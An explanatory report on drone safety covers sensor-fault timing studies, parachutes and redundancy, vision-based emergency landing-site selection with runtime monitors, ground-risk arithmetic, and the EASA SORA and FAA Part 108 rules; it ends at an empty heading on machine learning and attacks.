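Inertial sensor failures leave the least time to react. Parmar, Sundar and colleagues, in *Critical Sensor Failure Analysis for Proactive Mitigation in Secure System-on-Chip for UAVs*, ran PX4 on a real flight controller connected to a simulated hovering drone. They cut off one sensor's readings or replaced them with the sensor's highest or lowest possible value, then measured the time until the drone strayed more than 2 metres, overturned or had to land.

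| Sensor | Shortest time to failure |
|---|---|
| Gyroscope | 0.91 s |
| Accelerometer | 1.73 s |
| Satellite receiver | 2.84 s |
| Magnetometer | 112.89 s |
| Barometer | no failure |

Starting an emergency landing takes about 0.35 seconds, which leaves 0.56 seconds to detect a gyroscope fault. The most accurate of the four learned detectors in the study took 0.74 seconds on the flight controller's own accelerator, which is too slow. The other three took less than 7 milliseconds but were less accurate. A separate graphics computer could run the most accurate detector in a fraction of a millisecond, but encrypting and fingerprinting the data to secure the transfer took almost 2 seconds, so this option was also too slow.

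*A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience* (Khan, Ivaki and Madeira, 2024) tested longer flights, using ten simulated PX4 missions over Valencia. It fed seven kinds of false data, including frozen, random and extreme values, to the accelerometer, the gyroscope or both for 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds. That made 840 faulty flights, plus ten normal ones for comparison.

Drones completed 42.5% of missions when accelerometer data froze, but only 5% when it was random. With random or minimum gyroscope values, they completed 2.5%. They completed none when both sensors froze or gave random or minimum values. Across all faults lasting 30 seconds, they completed about 10% of missions.

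Khan and colleagues also counted a mission as unfinished if the drone started a fail-safe procedure, which may have ended in a safe landing, so these figures are not crash rates. All the faults began 90 seconds after takeoff, so the tests provide little evidence about faults during takeoff, when the drone is close to the ground. But together with the timings from Parmar and colleagues, the results show why a spare inertial unit has to take over almost at once, which leaves no time to ask a human supervisor what to do.

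### What each protection catches

No single protection covers all these faults:

| Protection | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated hardware | A part that stops; with three copies, also one that diverges | Faults that all copies share | Weight and power |
| Range check | Sudden, implausible values | Plausible errors and slow drifts | Up to 2.2% of computing time in *MAVFI* |
| Watchdog timer | Software that freezes | Software that keeps running with wrong numbers | Almost no weight or power, but time to restart |
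| Parachute | Loss of thrust or control, from most causes | Failures close to the ground; a broken trigger or line | Weight on every flight, and a small battery |

Duplicated hardware is hardest to justify on small drones. Hsiao and colleagues used a performance model to compare carrying three copies of the computer with using the team's software checks. In the model, the weight and heat of the extra computers made flights 6% longer on one drone and 91% longer on the much smaller DJI Spark.

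Extra propellers are often a better choice. The STSB assumed that each propeller unit fails once in 1,600 hours and that a four-propeller drone crashes if any unit fails, which gives one crash in 400 hours. For a six-propeller drone that can survive one failure, it calculated one crash in about 85,000 hours. The six-propeller calculation doubles the risk by counting every pair of propellers twice, but it also assumes that failures are independent. Ice or a software fault could stop several propellers at once, as the false landing signal did at Pendleton.

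A watchdog timer restarts a computer if its software fails to report in time. If the vision computer takes two seconds to restart, a drone at 15 metres a second flies 30 metres without new images, which may be acceptable at cruising height. Restarting the flight controller is more dangerous, because the drone could overturn before the restart finishes.

Fail-safe software can also fail. In *Glitch in the Sky* (2026), researchers disturbed the power supply of a flight controller while PX4 was selecting its response to a lost radio link. Some disturbances reset the processor, and others changed the selected action. A parachute trigger should therefore have its own processor and power supply. The M2's parachute had a separate 5-watt-hour battery, with less than 1% of the main battery's capacity. The STSB still criticised the design, because a failure of that battery or its control unit would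 have made the parachute useless.

A parachute greatly reduces the energy of a crash, but it doesn't make the drone harmless. An empty M2 falling from 60 metres hits the ground with about 6,500 joules. Its parachute cuts that by 98%, to around 118 joules, which is still above 80 joules, a limit for fatal injuries that many institutions have adopted from old military research.

The parachute also needs height to open, and it leaves no control over where the drone lands. If it takes two seconds to open, the drone falls about 20 metres first, so a parachute would not help during a delivery a few metres above a garden. Descending from 60 metres at 4 metres a second takes 15 seconds. In a wind of 8 metres a second, the strongest steady wind in which the M2 could fly, the drone would drift 120 metres in that time, perhaps from above an empty roof into a busy square.

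The STSB therefore recommended that the drone try to end the flight under control before it releases the parachute. In January, the M2 was still flying steadily when it shut down its motors, and a powered landing might have been possible. But without a satellite position, it would have needed a camera or another sensor to avoid drifting on the way down.

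## Choosing a place to land among people

A drone that still has thrust can choose where to land, while a drone under a parachute drifts with the wind. On 14 October 2025, an Amazon MK30 landed on a sidewalk during a delivery, causing no injuries or damage. In a statement, Amazon blamed unspecified external factors and said that the perception system "worked exactly as it was designed" in finding an appropriate place to land (DroneXL, 2025).

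### What Amazon's landings have shown

Amazon calls this a "Safe Contingent Landing" and describes it as deliberate. It leaves the drone little time. The MK30 and its successor, the MK30-2, operate at heights of 35 to 122 metres, according to heise online's *Amazon Prime Air*. A descent from 35 metres takes 25 seconds at the MK30's usual descent speed over a garden, about 1.4 metres a second.

A sidewalk is a defensible choice because it is flat, hard and free of cars, but pedestrians walk there. An outsider would need to know what other ground the drone could have reached and whether anybody was approaching to judge the choice. A photograph in a later DroneXL article (2026) shows an MK30 tipped nose-down on a residential sidewalk after an emergency landing, possibly the same landing. If so, the drone avoided people but did not land well.

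Independent evidence is less favourable than Amazon's statement. The NTSB investigated a February 2025 crash at Pendleton in which an MK30 hit a stationary cart during a test of this manoeuvre.

A few good landings would not be conclusive either. Even if 100 contingency landings had injured nobody, the true injury rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. Landings on empty lawns are also weak evidence of how well a drone avoids people. Outsiders have to get error rates from systems that researchers have published.

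### From a camera image to a landing spot

Suppose that a drone is 50 metres above a busy shopping district and has too little battery left to reach home. Its software could choose a spot in six steps:

1. Label the ground. A learned model assigns every pixel of the camera image to a category, such as road, grass or person. This is called semantic segmentation.
2. Remove the dangerous areas, such as roads, vehicles, water, buildings and people.
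3. Add a margin around them. A margin of 3.4 metres is 34 pixels wide if each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground.
4. Check slope and size. If the drone's feet are a metre apart and one side stands on a 15-centimetre kerb, the drone tilts by about 8.5 degrees.
5. Rank the remaining places by risk and distance, and fly to the best one.
6. Keep checking during the descent, and stop or move if the place is no longer clear.

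Labels alone are not enough for the fourth step, because a staircase and a flat square can both be labelled "paved". *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) presents a system that estimates flatness, slope and obstacles, and rejects any area smaller than the drone's minimum landing radius. The system also combines evidence from many images. If each image is four times as likely to look good over safe ground as over unsafe ground, three good images raise even odds that the ground is safe to 64 to 1. This calculation assumes that the errors in each image are independent, which is rarely true of successive images of the same ground.

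Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, found that some earlier systems treated flat roads as safe places to land, while others avoided them. They analysed the hazards of a 7-kilogram drone carrying emergency equipment such as defibrillators, and concluded that it should always avoid roads. A drone that lands on a busy road can cause a traffic crash that kills several people, even if it descends by parachute. They rated hitting a pedestrian as less severe, and expected a parachute to reduce the harm to a slight injury.

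This reasoning shaped the system in their next study. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, excluded roads, vehicles and buildings but not people, because the drone would open a parachute over the chosen spot. The software ranks the remaining places by a hazard score:

`hazard = 0.5 × ground score + 0.5 × closeness score`

The ground score is 0 for low vegetation, 1/3 for people, 2/3 for unidentified objects and 1 for trees, which may hide something underneath. The closeness score falls from 1 to 0 as the distance to the nearest forbidden object grows from 2 to 6 metres. The software would therefore choose a lawn packed with people 6 metres from a road, which scores 0.17, over an empty lawn 4 metres from a road, which scores 0.25.

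That ranking is hard to defend even for a drone with a parachute, because the Matternet M2 would have landed under its parachute with more energy than the usual limit for fatal injuries. A drone that lands under power with spinning propellers needs to exclude people as strictly as it excludes roads.

### A monitor that takes a closer look

A runtime monitor separately checks during flight whether a model's output can be trusted. Guerin and colleagues needed one because all the later steps depend on the model's labels. They trained and tested their system on UAVid, a set of high-resolution city images taken from about 50 metres with the camera tilted at 45 degrees. It has 200 images for training and 70 for validation, and people labelled every pixel.

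The segmentation model takes about a minute to process a full image, so the system first shrinks the image to about a quarter of its width. It finds possible landing sites in the small version, then the monitor runs the same model on a full-resolution patch around the best site. If the patch contains a road, a vehicle or a building, the monitor rejects the site and checks the next one. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens its parachute where it is.

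The team also altered the images to imitate bad conditions and camera faults. The monitor made these errors:

| Images | Unsafe sites accepted | Safe sites rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 18% | 11% |
| Changed brightness | 14% | 17% |
| Fog | 34% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 6% | 51% |

The study also gives the share of rejected sites that were actually unsafe, so the share of all sites that were unsafe before monitoring can be calculated. In unaltered images, it was about 36%, although the model had found nothing wrong with any of the sites. Among the sites the monitor accepted, about 10% were unsafe. In fog, about half of all sites and nearly a third of accepted sites were unsafe. These figures count sites with only a sliver of road at the edge as unsafe, and the drone flies to the best-ranked site, which may be safer than average.

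The system was still much better than opening a parachute on the spot. It lowered the average hazard by 0.65 in unaltered images and by 0.43 in fog, on a scale where a site with anything forbidden scores 1 and any other site scores at most 0.5. The monitor accounted for 0.14 of the reduction in unaltered images and 0.10 in fog.

A stricter monitor is not always safer. When the monitor was set to reject doubtful areas too, it accepted only 10% of the unsafe sites but rejected 19% of the safe ones. The overall improvement fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.63, because a drone that rejects every site comes down by parachute on whatever is below. With 70 images the difference could be due to chance, but designers should measure where the drone lands as well as how many errors the monitor catches.

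### Disagreement between repeated predictions

A monitor can also run the same model several times on the same image, with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off each time. If the model has learned something thoroughly, it should reach the same answer through different parts, so widely varying answers are a warning. In the 2021 version, Guerin and colleagues accepted a pixel as free of road only if:

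`μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125`

Here μ is the average road score over the runs and σ is the standard deviation. The limit is one eighth, the score that a random guess among eight categories would give. A pixel with an average road score of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a total of 0.08 and passes. A pixel with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.04 has a total of 0.17, so the monitor rejects it.

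Repetition is necessary because a single score does not measure confidence. The model calculates a raw number for each category and converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1. With two categories, grass and road, the conversion is:

`grass score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)`

If the raw numbers are 8 for grass and 2 for road, grass gets a score of 0.998. The score depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so a strange scene that happens to produce a large difference gets the same near-certain score as a familiar lawn. The known classes share the whole total, which leaves none for scenes unlike anything in the training images.

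The 2021 study included such a scene, a photograph from outside the UAVid dataset, taken at sunset and from a different height. The model clearly failed on it. The monitor flagged much of the road the model had missed, but Guerin and colleagues acknowledged that the monitor still missed many areas with roads.

In the larger 2022 test, adding repeated predictions to the high-resolution check did not reduce the share of unsafe sites accepted, which stayed at 18%, and it raised the average time per image from 2 seconds to about 35. Guerin and colleagues suspect the repeated predictions didn't help because their network had too few layers with parts that could be switched off. But even a better version would compare copies of one model, all trained on the same images, so the copies could all make the same mistake.

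*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), a paper on estimating an aircraft's position during landing, warns that uncertainty estimates also become inaccurate in unusual conditions and can leave an aircraft "confidently misguided". It addresses this by adapting a consistency check from satellite navigation. A similar check for choosing a landing site could compare the camera's labels with a stored road map. Changes in lighting, such as at sunset, would not affect the map, but it would not show people or parked cars.

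### Why pixel accuracy hides missed people

Developers often report the share of pixels that a model labels correctly. That share shows almost nothing about how well the model detects people, because they fill so few pixels. From a height of 50 metres, a downward camera with a view of 60 by 45 degrees covers about 2,400 square metres. If each person takes up a quarter of a square metre, 40 people cover 10 square metres, or 0.4% of the image. A model that labeled all of them as pavement could still get 99.6% of pixels right.

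A fairer measure is intersection over union (IoU). For each category, it divides the area where the model's labels and the true labels overlap by the total area they cover together. A model that finds no people scores zero for people. But researchers usually average the scores over all categories, which can hide the zero again. With five categories, a model that scores 80% on four and zero on people averages 64%.

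A landing system should be judged by how often it accepts a site with a person in it. By this measure, a crowd can be easier to avoid than one person. If a detector finds each person 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it would almost never miss all ten people on a lawn, and finding one is enough to reject the lawn. It would miss a child alone there 1 time in 20. In fog or darkness, the misses are no longer independent, and the detector may miss the whole crowd at once.

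It is hard to outline each person separately when people stand close together. A crowd detector can instead estimate the density of people in each patch of ground, so the drone can avoid any area where the density is not close to zero. Adding up the patches gives a count of the people. *ViVa-SAFELAND* (2025), which presents a tool for testing landing software, describes earlier work in which a small network located people in dense scenes. The network ran in real time on a low-cost processor while a person flew the drone.

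A camera also can't show where a crowd will be in ten minutes. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) describes a model that combines overhead images with information about nearby places. In one test question, the model has to sort sites including a metro depot, a scenic area and farmland at 9 a.m. on a Thursday, with a football match taking place nearby. This could help a drone avoid a path that will soon fill with spectators, but running such a model on board is still future work.

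### Night, fog and an unfamiliar town

Labels get much worse when conditions differ from those in the training images. Barbato, Caligiuri and Zanuttigh (2025), in *FlyAwareV2*, measured this with about 288,000 simulated drone images and 2,000 real ones. The table gives the average IoU over five categories (buildings, roads, vehicles, vegetation and people) for a model trained only on simulated images:

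| Test condition | Simulated, trained on clear days | Simulated, trained on all conditions | Real, trained on clear days | Real, trained on all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 75% | 72% | 49% | 50% |
| Night | 14% | 55% | 21% | 23% |
| Rain | 34% | 71% | 38% | 48% |
| Fog | 10% | 62% | 13% | 38% |

Training on all conditions lowered performance only slightly in daylight and improved it greatly in fog, but it barely helped on the night versions of real images. Further training on unlabeled real images raised the night score to only 29%. However, the team made the night, rain and fog versions of the real test images by altering daytime photographs with software. Part of the gap may come from these alterations, and the test does not include effects such as water on the lens.

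Barbato and colleagues do not give a separate score for people. Even the all-conditions model, which averaged 64.5% overall on simulated images, could have reached that score while missing every person.

Changing towns hurt performance as much as fog did. With all 28 detailed categories, a model trained in one simulated town scored between 33% and 51% there but between 3% and 16% in the other towns, partly because some categories did not exist in every town. A model trained in all the towns did far better, so an operator should collect images in a new city before opening there.

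The results for height matter especially for landing, because a descending drone sees the ground from a range of heights. A model trained only at 80 metres scored 44% there, 30% at 50 metres and 10% at 20 metres. The camera also tilted differently at each height, so the test doesn't separate the effect of height from that of viewing angle. Training at all three heights kept the score above 40% at each. A developer who tests only at cruising height could easily miss that a model fails as the drone gets close to people.

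### How fast a small computer can check the ground

Guerin and colleagues ran their 2021 monitor on a workstation graphics card, where ten predictions for one patch took nearly 5 seconds. In *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), Qian, Yang and colleagues tested a newer system on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer suited to drones. One assessment took 1.04 seconds, and the computer drew 12.3 watts.

The system handles perception and decisions separately. A compact learned model labels the image, and ordinary software turns the labels into a list of facts, such as "region 4 is paved" and "region 4 is near a person". The software then applies hand-checked rules to identify hazardous regions, and ranks a region only after it has stayed free of hazards over several images. Applying the rules took only 20 milliseconds. A language model helped draft the rules beforehand but did not run on the drone. After each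 decision, an engineer can look up which rule rejected which region.

In 72 simulated scenes, the system chose a spot inside the safe zone 61 times. The best of four competing systems did so 57 times, and a much faster one, which made eight assessments a second, did so 47 times. Most of the remaining failures came from wrong labels. In one scene, the model labelled pavement as gravel and pipes as pavement, and no rule could correct those errors. The scenes contained few moving obstacles, and no drone flew, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a crowded square.

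### People who walk in after the choice

People walk at about 1.4 metres a second on average, the same speed at which the MK30 descends over a garden. A person standing as far from the landing spot as the drone is high can therefore reach it at the same moment as the drone. For a descent from 50 metres, a fixed margin would have to extend 50 metres on every side to rule this out, and no shopping district has that much clear space. The drone therefore has to start its descent with a smaller margin and keep checking for people on the way down.

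How often it will have to give up a site depends on how busy the site is. If people cross at random moments:

`P(site stays clear) = e^(−crossings per second × seconds)`

A descent from 50 metres takes about 36 seconds. If people cross the landing site once a minute, it has a 55% chance of staying clear throughout the descent, but at six crossings a minute the chance is only 3%. A descent from 10 metres takes 7 seconds, which raises the busier site's chance of staying clear to 49%. Waiting at 10 metres for a gap would therefore work better than starting over from 50 metres, provided that the drone can still hover safely.

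de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*, built a system that pauses in this way. It gives each patch of ground a risk from 0 for grass to 4 for vehicles and pedestrians, and remembers the highest risk it has seen there:

`remembered risk = max(previous remembered risk, current risk)`

The software still marks a patch of ground as dangerous just after someone has crossed it. It selects a low-risk spot close to the drone, averages the spot's position over several images, and lets the drone descend only while that position remains stable.

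The team tested the system on recorded video of four city scenes, with 100 simulated landings in each. With people and vehicles moving, 90 to 100% of landings succeeded, compared with 45 to 66% for randomly chosen spots. On still images from the same scenes, 98 to 100% succeeded, so movement lowered the success rate by up to 10 percentage points.

A landing counts as a success here if nothing dangerous is within half a metre of the landing point. This is a weak standard, because a drone one metre across would fill that circle. In the busiest scene, 20% of the system's landings had a person, vehicle or other hazard within 1 metre, and another 26% had one between 1 and 2 metres away. The tests also ran the software on a desktop graphics card and used recordings, in which people could not react to a drone coming down.

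A drone that permanently marks ground as dangerous wherever people have crossed it runs out of places to go in a crowd. If people cross each patch once a minute on average, 95% of the ground is marked after three minutes. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) uses a 3-second memory in simulated low flights through a town with two moving vehicles and two walkers. At one crossing a minute, this would mark only about 5% of the ground at any moment, but the drone would soon forget a busy path.

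Memory also can't reveal a hazard that has not appeared yet. In one example, the system by de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues chose a road because it was free of traffic at that moment. The rule used by Guerin and colleagues would have forbidden that choice, and it is better for a slow descent. In 36 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 500 metres, so it could start far outside the camera's view and still reach the drone before it lands.

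The drone needs a faster sensor for the last few metres of its descent. The Jetson makes one assessment a second, so up to 2 seconds can pass between a person stepping into the landing area and the computer responding. With that delay and the braking assumed earlier, a drone descending at 1.4 metres a second would drop about 3 metres before stopping. Below roughly 5 metres, it could not stop above the head of a person 1.8 metres tall. A downward-pointing lidar or ultrasound sensor that halts the descent whenever something rises above the expected ground would react much sooner, without needing to recognise the object as a person.

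## How the risk to people on the ground is calculated and regulated

Ground risk is the expected harm to people below a drone, usually given as deaths per flight hour. The basic calculation multiplies four numbers:

`deaths per flight hour = crash rate × people per square metre × impact area × chance that a struck person dies`

Consider a hypothetical drone that crashes once in 10,000 flight hours. It is 2 metres across and falls straight down, and a person is about 60 centimetres across, so it hits anyone standing within 1.3 metres of its centre. The impact area is therefore π × 1.3², or about 5 square metres. Suppose also that everybody is outdoors and that everyone the drone hits dies.

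| Place | People per square metre | Deaths per crash | Deaths per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb (2,000 per km²) | 0.002 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million |
| Dense district (20,000 per km²) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Crowd | 1 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |

European regulators aim for fewer than one death per million flight hours. In this example, the risk is right at that limit in the suburb, ten times the limit in the dense district and 500 times the limit over the crowd. If nine out of ten people in the suburb were under roofs that the drone could not break through, the risk there would fall tenfold, but a crowd in the open has no such protection.

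A target per flight hour doesn't limit total deaths. If Amazon's nearly 6,000 daily flights last 15 minutes each, the fleet flies 1,500 hours a day. At one death per million hours, it would kill someone about every 22 months. With the 22,000 daily deliveries that the FAA has assessed for Texas, it would kill someone about every six months.

### How hard a falling drone hits

Ignoring air drag, the energy of a falling drone is its mass times gravity times height. For an 80-pound drone (36.3 kilograms) falling 200 feet (61 metres):

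`36.3 × 9.81 × 61 ≈ 22,000 joules, or 22 kJ`

That is about 270 times the 80 J limit for fatal injuries. A drone that loses power while cruising at 67 miles an hour has another 16 kJ from its forward speed. Even a fall from 13 feet, the height at which the MK30 releases a parcel, produces 1.4 kJ. The assumption that everyone struck dies is therefore reasonable for a direct hit, although a glancing blow transfers only part of the energy.

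A drone of this weight would have to descend at no more than 2.1 metres a second to stay below 80 joules. Matternet's much lighter drone hit Lake Zurich at about twice that speed under its parachute.

### Why the most frequent failure may not be the worst

The same formula can rank failures. The frequencies below are again assumptions. The calculation also assumes that everyone struck dies, except in the powered landing, where the drone comes down slowly and kills 1 in 100 of the people it strikes.

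| Failure | Events per million hours | Deaths per event | Deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable strike over a suburban garden | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Motor shutdown over a dense district | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Powered landing in a crowd | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Motor shutdown over a crowd | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Cable strikes are the most frequent accident in this example, but preventing all of them would remove only 7% of the expected deaths, while keeping the drone away from crowds would remove 79%. The last two rows also show the value of keeping the motors running, since landings in a crowd are ten times as frequent as motor shutdowns over a crowd but cause a tenth as many deaths.

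*Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* calculates a fatality rate along the flight path, for four kinds of event that end a flight, because a single average for the whole flight can hide dangerous stretches. A planner can then identify and reroute those stretches.

Averages are especially misleading if drones crash more often where more people live. Suppose a drone spends a tenth of its time over the dense district and the rest over the suburb, and is ten times as likely to crash in the district because towers block and reflect satellite signals. Multiplying the average crash rate by the average population density would then give only a third of the true risk.

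Impact area also depends on how the drone comes down. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) combines the last two factors of the formula into a "critical area", the area in which a person would be expected to die. EASA bases its standard calculation on a fixed-wing aircraft, which comes down at a shallow angle and sweeps over more ground than a drone that drops vertically. It also offers a model that gives a smaller area for steep crashes.

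A commenter objected that EASA's steep-crash model ignores drones that fly into the ground under power. The objection is sound, and it applies to several failures that begin with a wrong position estimate. A drone descending at 10 degrees below horizontal travels about 10 metres forward as it drops through the height of a person. With the sizes assumed above, it could hit anyone in an area of about 32 square metres, six times the area for a vertical fall. EASA partly accepted the comment and clarified its definition.

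### The European method

Most of the risky drone flights in Europe need an authorisation based on a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method and published version 2.5 in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU adopted version 2.5 through EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), which also left version 2.0 in force. Norway accepted new applications under the old version until 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Norwegian permits last two years, so some flights there may rely on the old version into 2028.

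The rules are in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). An operator doesn't have to calculate expected deaths, because tables do most of the work:

1. Find the ground-risk class. It depends on the drone's size and top speed, and on the highest population density under the route and a safety buffer around it. Each step up in population density, usually a factor of ten, adds one class.
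2. Subtract points for mitigations, such as roofs that shelter people or a parachute. A point should correspond to about 90% less risk.
3. Find the air-risk class, from a to d, which reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft.
4. Combine the two classes into an assurance level from I to VI. A higher level means that the operator has to show more convincingly that the drone will stay under control.
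5. Check containment, the measures that stop a drone from flying off into areas outside the approved volume.
6. Provide evidence for 17 safety objectives, such as maintenance, crew training and a design suited to bad weather.

EASA grades each mitigation and objective on both its effect and the quality of the evidence for it, and uses the lower grade. A parachute that performs excellently still gets the lowest grade if the only evidence is the operator's word. The evidence matters because parachutes can fail, as one did over Zurich when its line snapped.

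The 90% requirement is stricter than it may seem. Suppose that a parachute opens in 95% of failures and that one in five people struck by the slowed drone still dies. The remaining risk is:

`0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24`

This parachute removes 76% of the risk, which is not enough for a point.

### One urban flight through the tables

A hypothetical drone has the MK30's top speed of 32.6 metres a second and a maximum dimension between 1 and 3 metres. It delivers parcels in a dense district, and on market days its route passes a square packed with people. In this example, its parachute is good enough for one point, EASA accepts one point for sheltering in the district, and the air-risk class is c.

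| Step | Ordinary day | Market day |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | Under 50,000 per km² | Over 50,000 per km² |
| Starting ground-risk class | 7 | 8 |
| Sheltering | −1 | 0 |
| Parachute | −1 | −1 |
| Final ground-risk class | 5 | 7 |
| Assurance level | IV | VI |
| Evidence for the design | EASA verification report | EASA type certificate |

The market raises the starting class by only one, but the operator can also no longer subtract a point for sheltering, because people in an open square have no roof over them. The assurance level rises from IV to VI, and the drone now needs a type certificate, the kind of design approval that crewed aircraft have. Without the parachute, the market-day flight would end in class 8, which is too high for SORA.

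Even if the drone doesn't fly over the square, the risk calculation includes the square if it lies within the strip required on each side of the route. That strip consists of a buffer and room for normal navigation errors. As a starting point, the buffer is as wide as the drone is high, so a drone at 61 metres needs a buffer of at least 61 metres on each side.

For containment, the operator assesses the area the drone could reach in three minutes at top speed, which here extends 5.9 kilometres. At level IV, the lowest grade of containment is enough unless more than 400,000 people gather outdoors within a kilometre. A stadium with 60,000 spectators in that zone would not change this, but at level III it would raise the requirement to medium, because EASA has less evidence that a level III drone stays under control.

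The level also determines how much evidence the 17 objectives need. At level IV, four of them require the highest grade: a competent operator, sound procedures, adequate external services and a design qualified for adverse conditions. The last applies directly to contextual faults. A manufacturer would have to show, for example, that dust or rain within the drone's approved limits does not corrupt its height measurement.

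The calculated risk is only as accurate as the population map. EASA's maps give one value for each area, though later versions may separate day from night or summer from winter. EASA warns that maps based on census data can show shops and recreation areas as unpopulated because nobody lives there. A shopping street that is crowded at noon may therefore appear nearly empty on the map.

Population maps can also hide a crowd by averaging it over a large grid square. For flights below 500 feet, EASA suggests squares of 200 by 200 metres. If 1,000 people stand in a market of 1,000 square metres and the rest of the square is empty, the map shows 25,000 people per square kilometre, which is typical of a dense district. The density in the market itself is 40 times as high. EASA's separate category for assemblies of people can correct this, but only if someone identifies the market as an assembly.

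### How many hours would prove it?

The formula also gives the highest crash rate that meets the target. With the 5-square-metre impact area, a drone could crash at most once every 10,000 hours over the suburb, once every 100,000 hours over the dense district and once every 5 million hours over the crowd.

To show this by flying alone, with 95% confidence, a fleet would need about three times as many hours without a single crash:

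| Place | Crash-free hours needed | Time at 1,500 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 30,000 | 20 days |
| Dense district | 300,000 | 200 days |
| Crowd | 15 million | 27 years |

Even if the MK30 had never crashed in its 1,070 hours of test flights, those flights would have shown only that it crashes less than about once every 357 hours. Flight experience can provide good evidence for a suburb within weeks, but an operator that started over a dense district would expose the people below before it had measured the risk to them. The operator can gather evidence in suburbs first, but flying among towers is harder, so the suburban crash rate may not apply there.

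For the highest-risk drones, regulators therefore also rely on analysing the design. EASA proposed a limit of one catastrophic failure per 100 million flight hours at level VI. Several commenters called such limits arbitrary and stricter than those for crewed aviation, while EASA argued that they follow from SORA's safety target. The figures support EASA if the limit applies to each kind of failure separately, because twenty kinds of failure at that limit would together cause one crash in 5 million hours, the maximum allowed over a crowd.

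### What the FAA has proposed

In the United States, routine flights beyond a pilot's sight still depend on individual permissions. In November 2026, the FAA gave the company Skyways a waiver to fly from Louisiana to an oil platform, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026). Most of that route is over water, so the number of people per square metre is close to zero. A city flight has to limit risk through the other factors in the formula.

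The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would replace case-by-case permissions with two general routes, a permit and a certificate. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the permit as covering lower-risk work, with limits on aircraft weight, fleet size and the population density of the area below. The weight limit for parcel delivery is 55 pounds, so the MK30, at 78 pounds, would need a certificate. Certificates would allow larger aircraft and fleets and more flights over people, but would require further safety procedures and a training programme, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*.

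According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators' Sight*, the FAA's proposal sorts land into population categories, each with its own restrictions, and bans flights over open-air assemblies. EASA's tables assign crowds a higher risk class but still allow a small enough drone to fly over them with enough evidence. The FAA's ban is simpler and easier to enforce, but a drone that has a false position estimate or is looking for an emergency landing spot could still end up over a crowd.

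Operators would also have to get approval for the area they fly in and make checks before each flight, and would normally stay below 400 feet. DLA Piper lists further requirements for record-keeping, fitness for duty, security vetting of certain staff and cybersecurity policies.

### Who has to give way

The most disputed part of Part 108 concerns collisions in the air. Many crewed aircraft broadcast their position with a system called ADS-B, but some do not. The proposal would give drones priority over crewed aircraft that broadcast with neither ADS-B nor an approved portable device. DroneXL (2026) describes this as reversing a foundational rule of the air. According to AirData, a drone software company, the FAA received nearly 3,100 comments, more than half of them about right of way.

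Under the exceptions AVweb lists, crewed aircraft would keep their priority near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busy airports, and over areas in the highest population category. Crowded cities mostly fall under these exceptions. A drone there would have to give way to a helicopter that broadcasts nothing, so the drone would need cameras, radar or ground-based sensors to detect it.

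Amazon and AOPA, the pilots' association, both want drones to be able to detect such aircraft. Much of the drone industry is more concerned with getting a workable rule. AUVSI, an industry association, argues in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the existing "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" has limited growth and slowed innovation. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* in November 2026 expected the rule to be a starting point for commercial growth.

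AOPA and Amazon have the better argument for cities, where medical and police helicopters fly low and may arrive without warning. But a drone that detects another aircraft must still avoid it, and EASA expects drones below 500 feet to do so mostly by descending rapidly. Over a city, that brings the drone closer to cranes, cables and people. The MK30 that hit a cart at Pendleton had just descended because of another drone. Since avoiding a collision in the air can increase the risk on the ground, tests should measure both risks.

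The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to AVweb. A right-of-way rule depends on both, because a drone cannot give way to an aircraft it has neither detected nor received a signal from.

The FAA's final rule is late. President Trump ordered the agency to finish it within 240 days. DroneXL puts that deadline at 1 February 2026 and DLA Piper at 2 April, apparently because one counts from the order and the other from the proposal. In January, the FAA instead asked for more comments on right of way and broadcasting equipment in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. It sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July, but Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108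 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its content was not public. The review was still under way on 3 December 2026, four days before a deadline set by Congress. The disputed provisions may therefore differ in the final text.

### Machine learning and deliberate attacks

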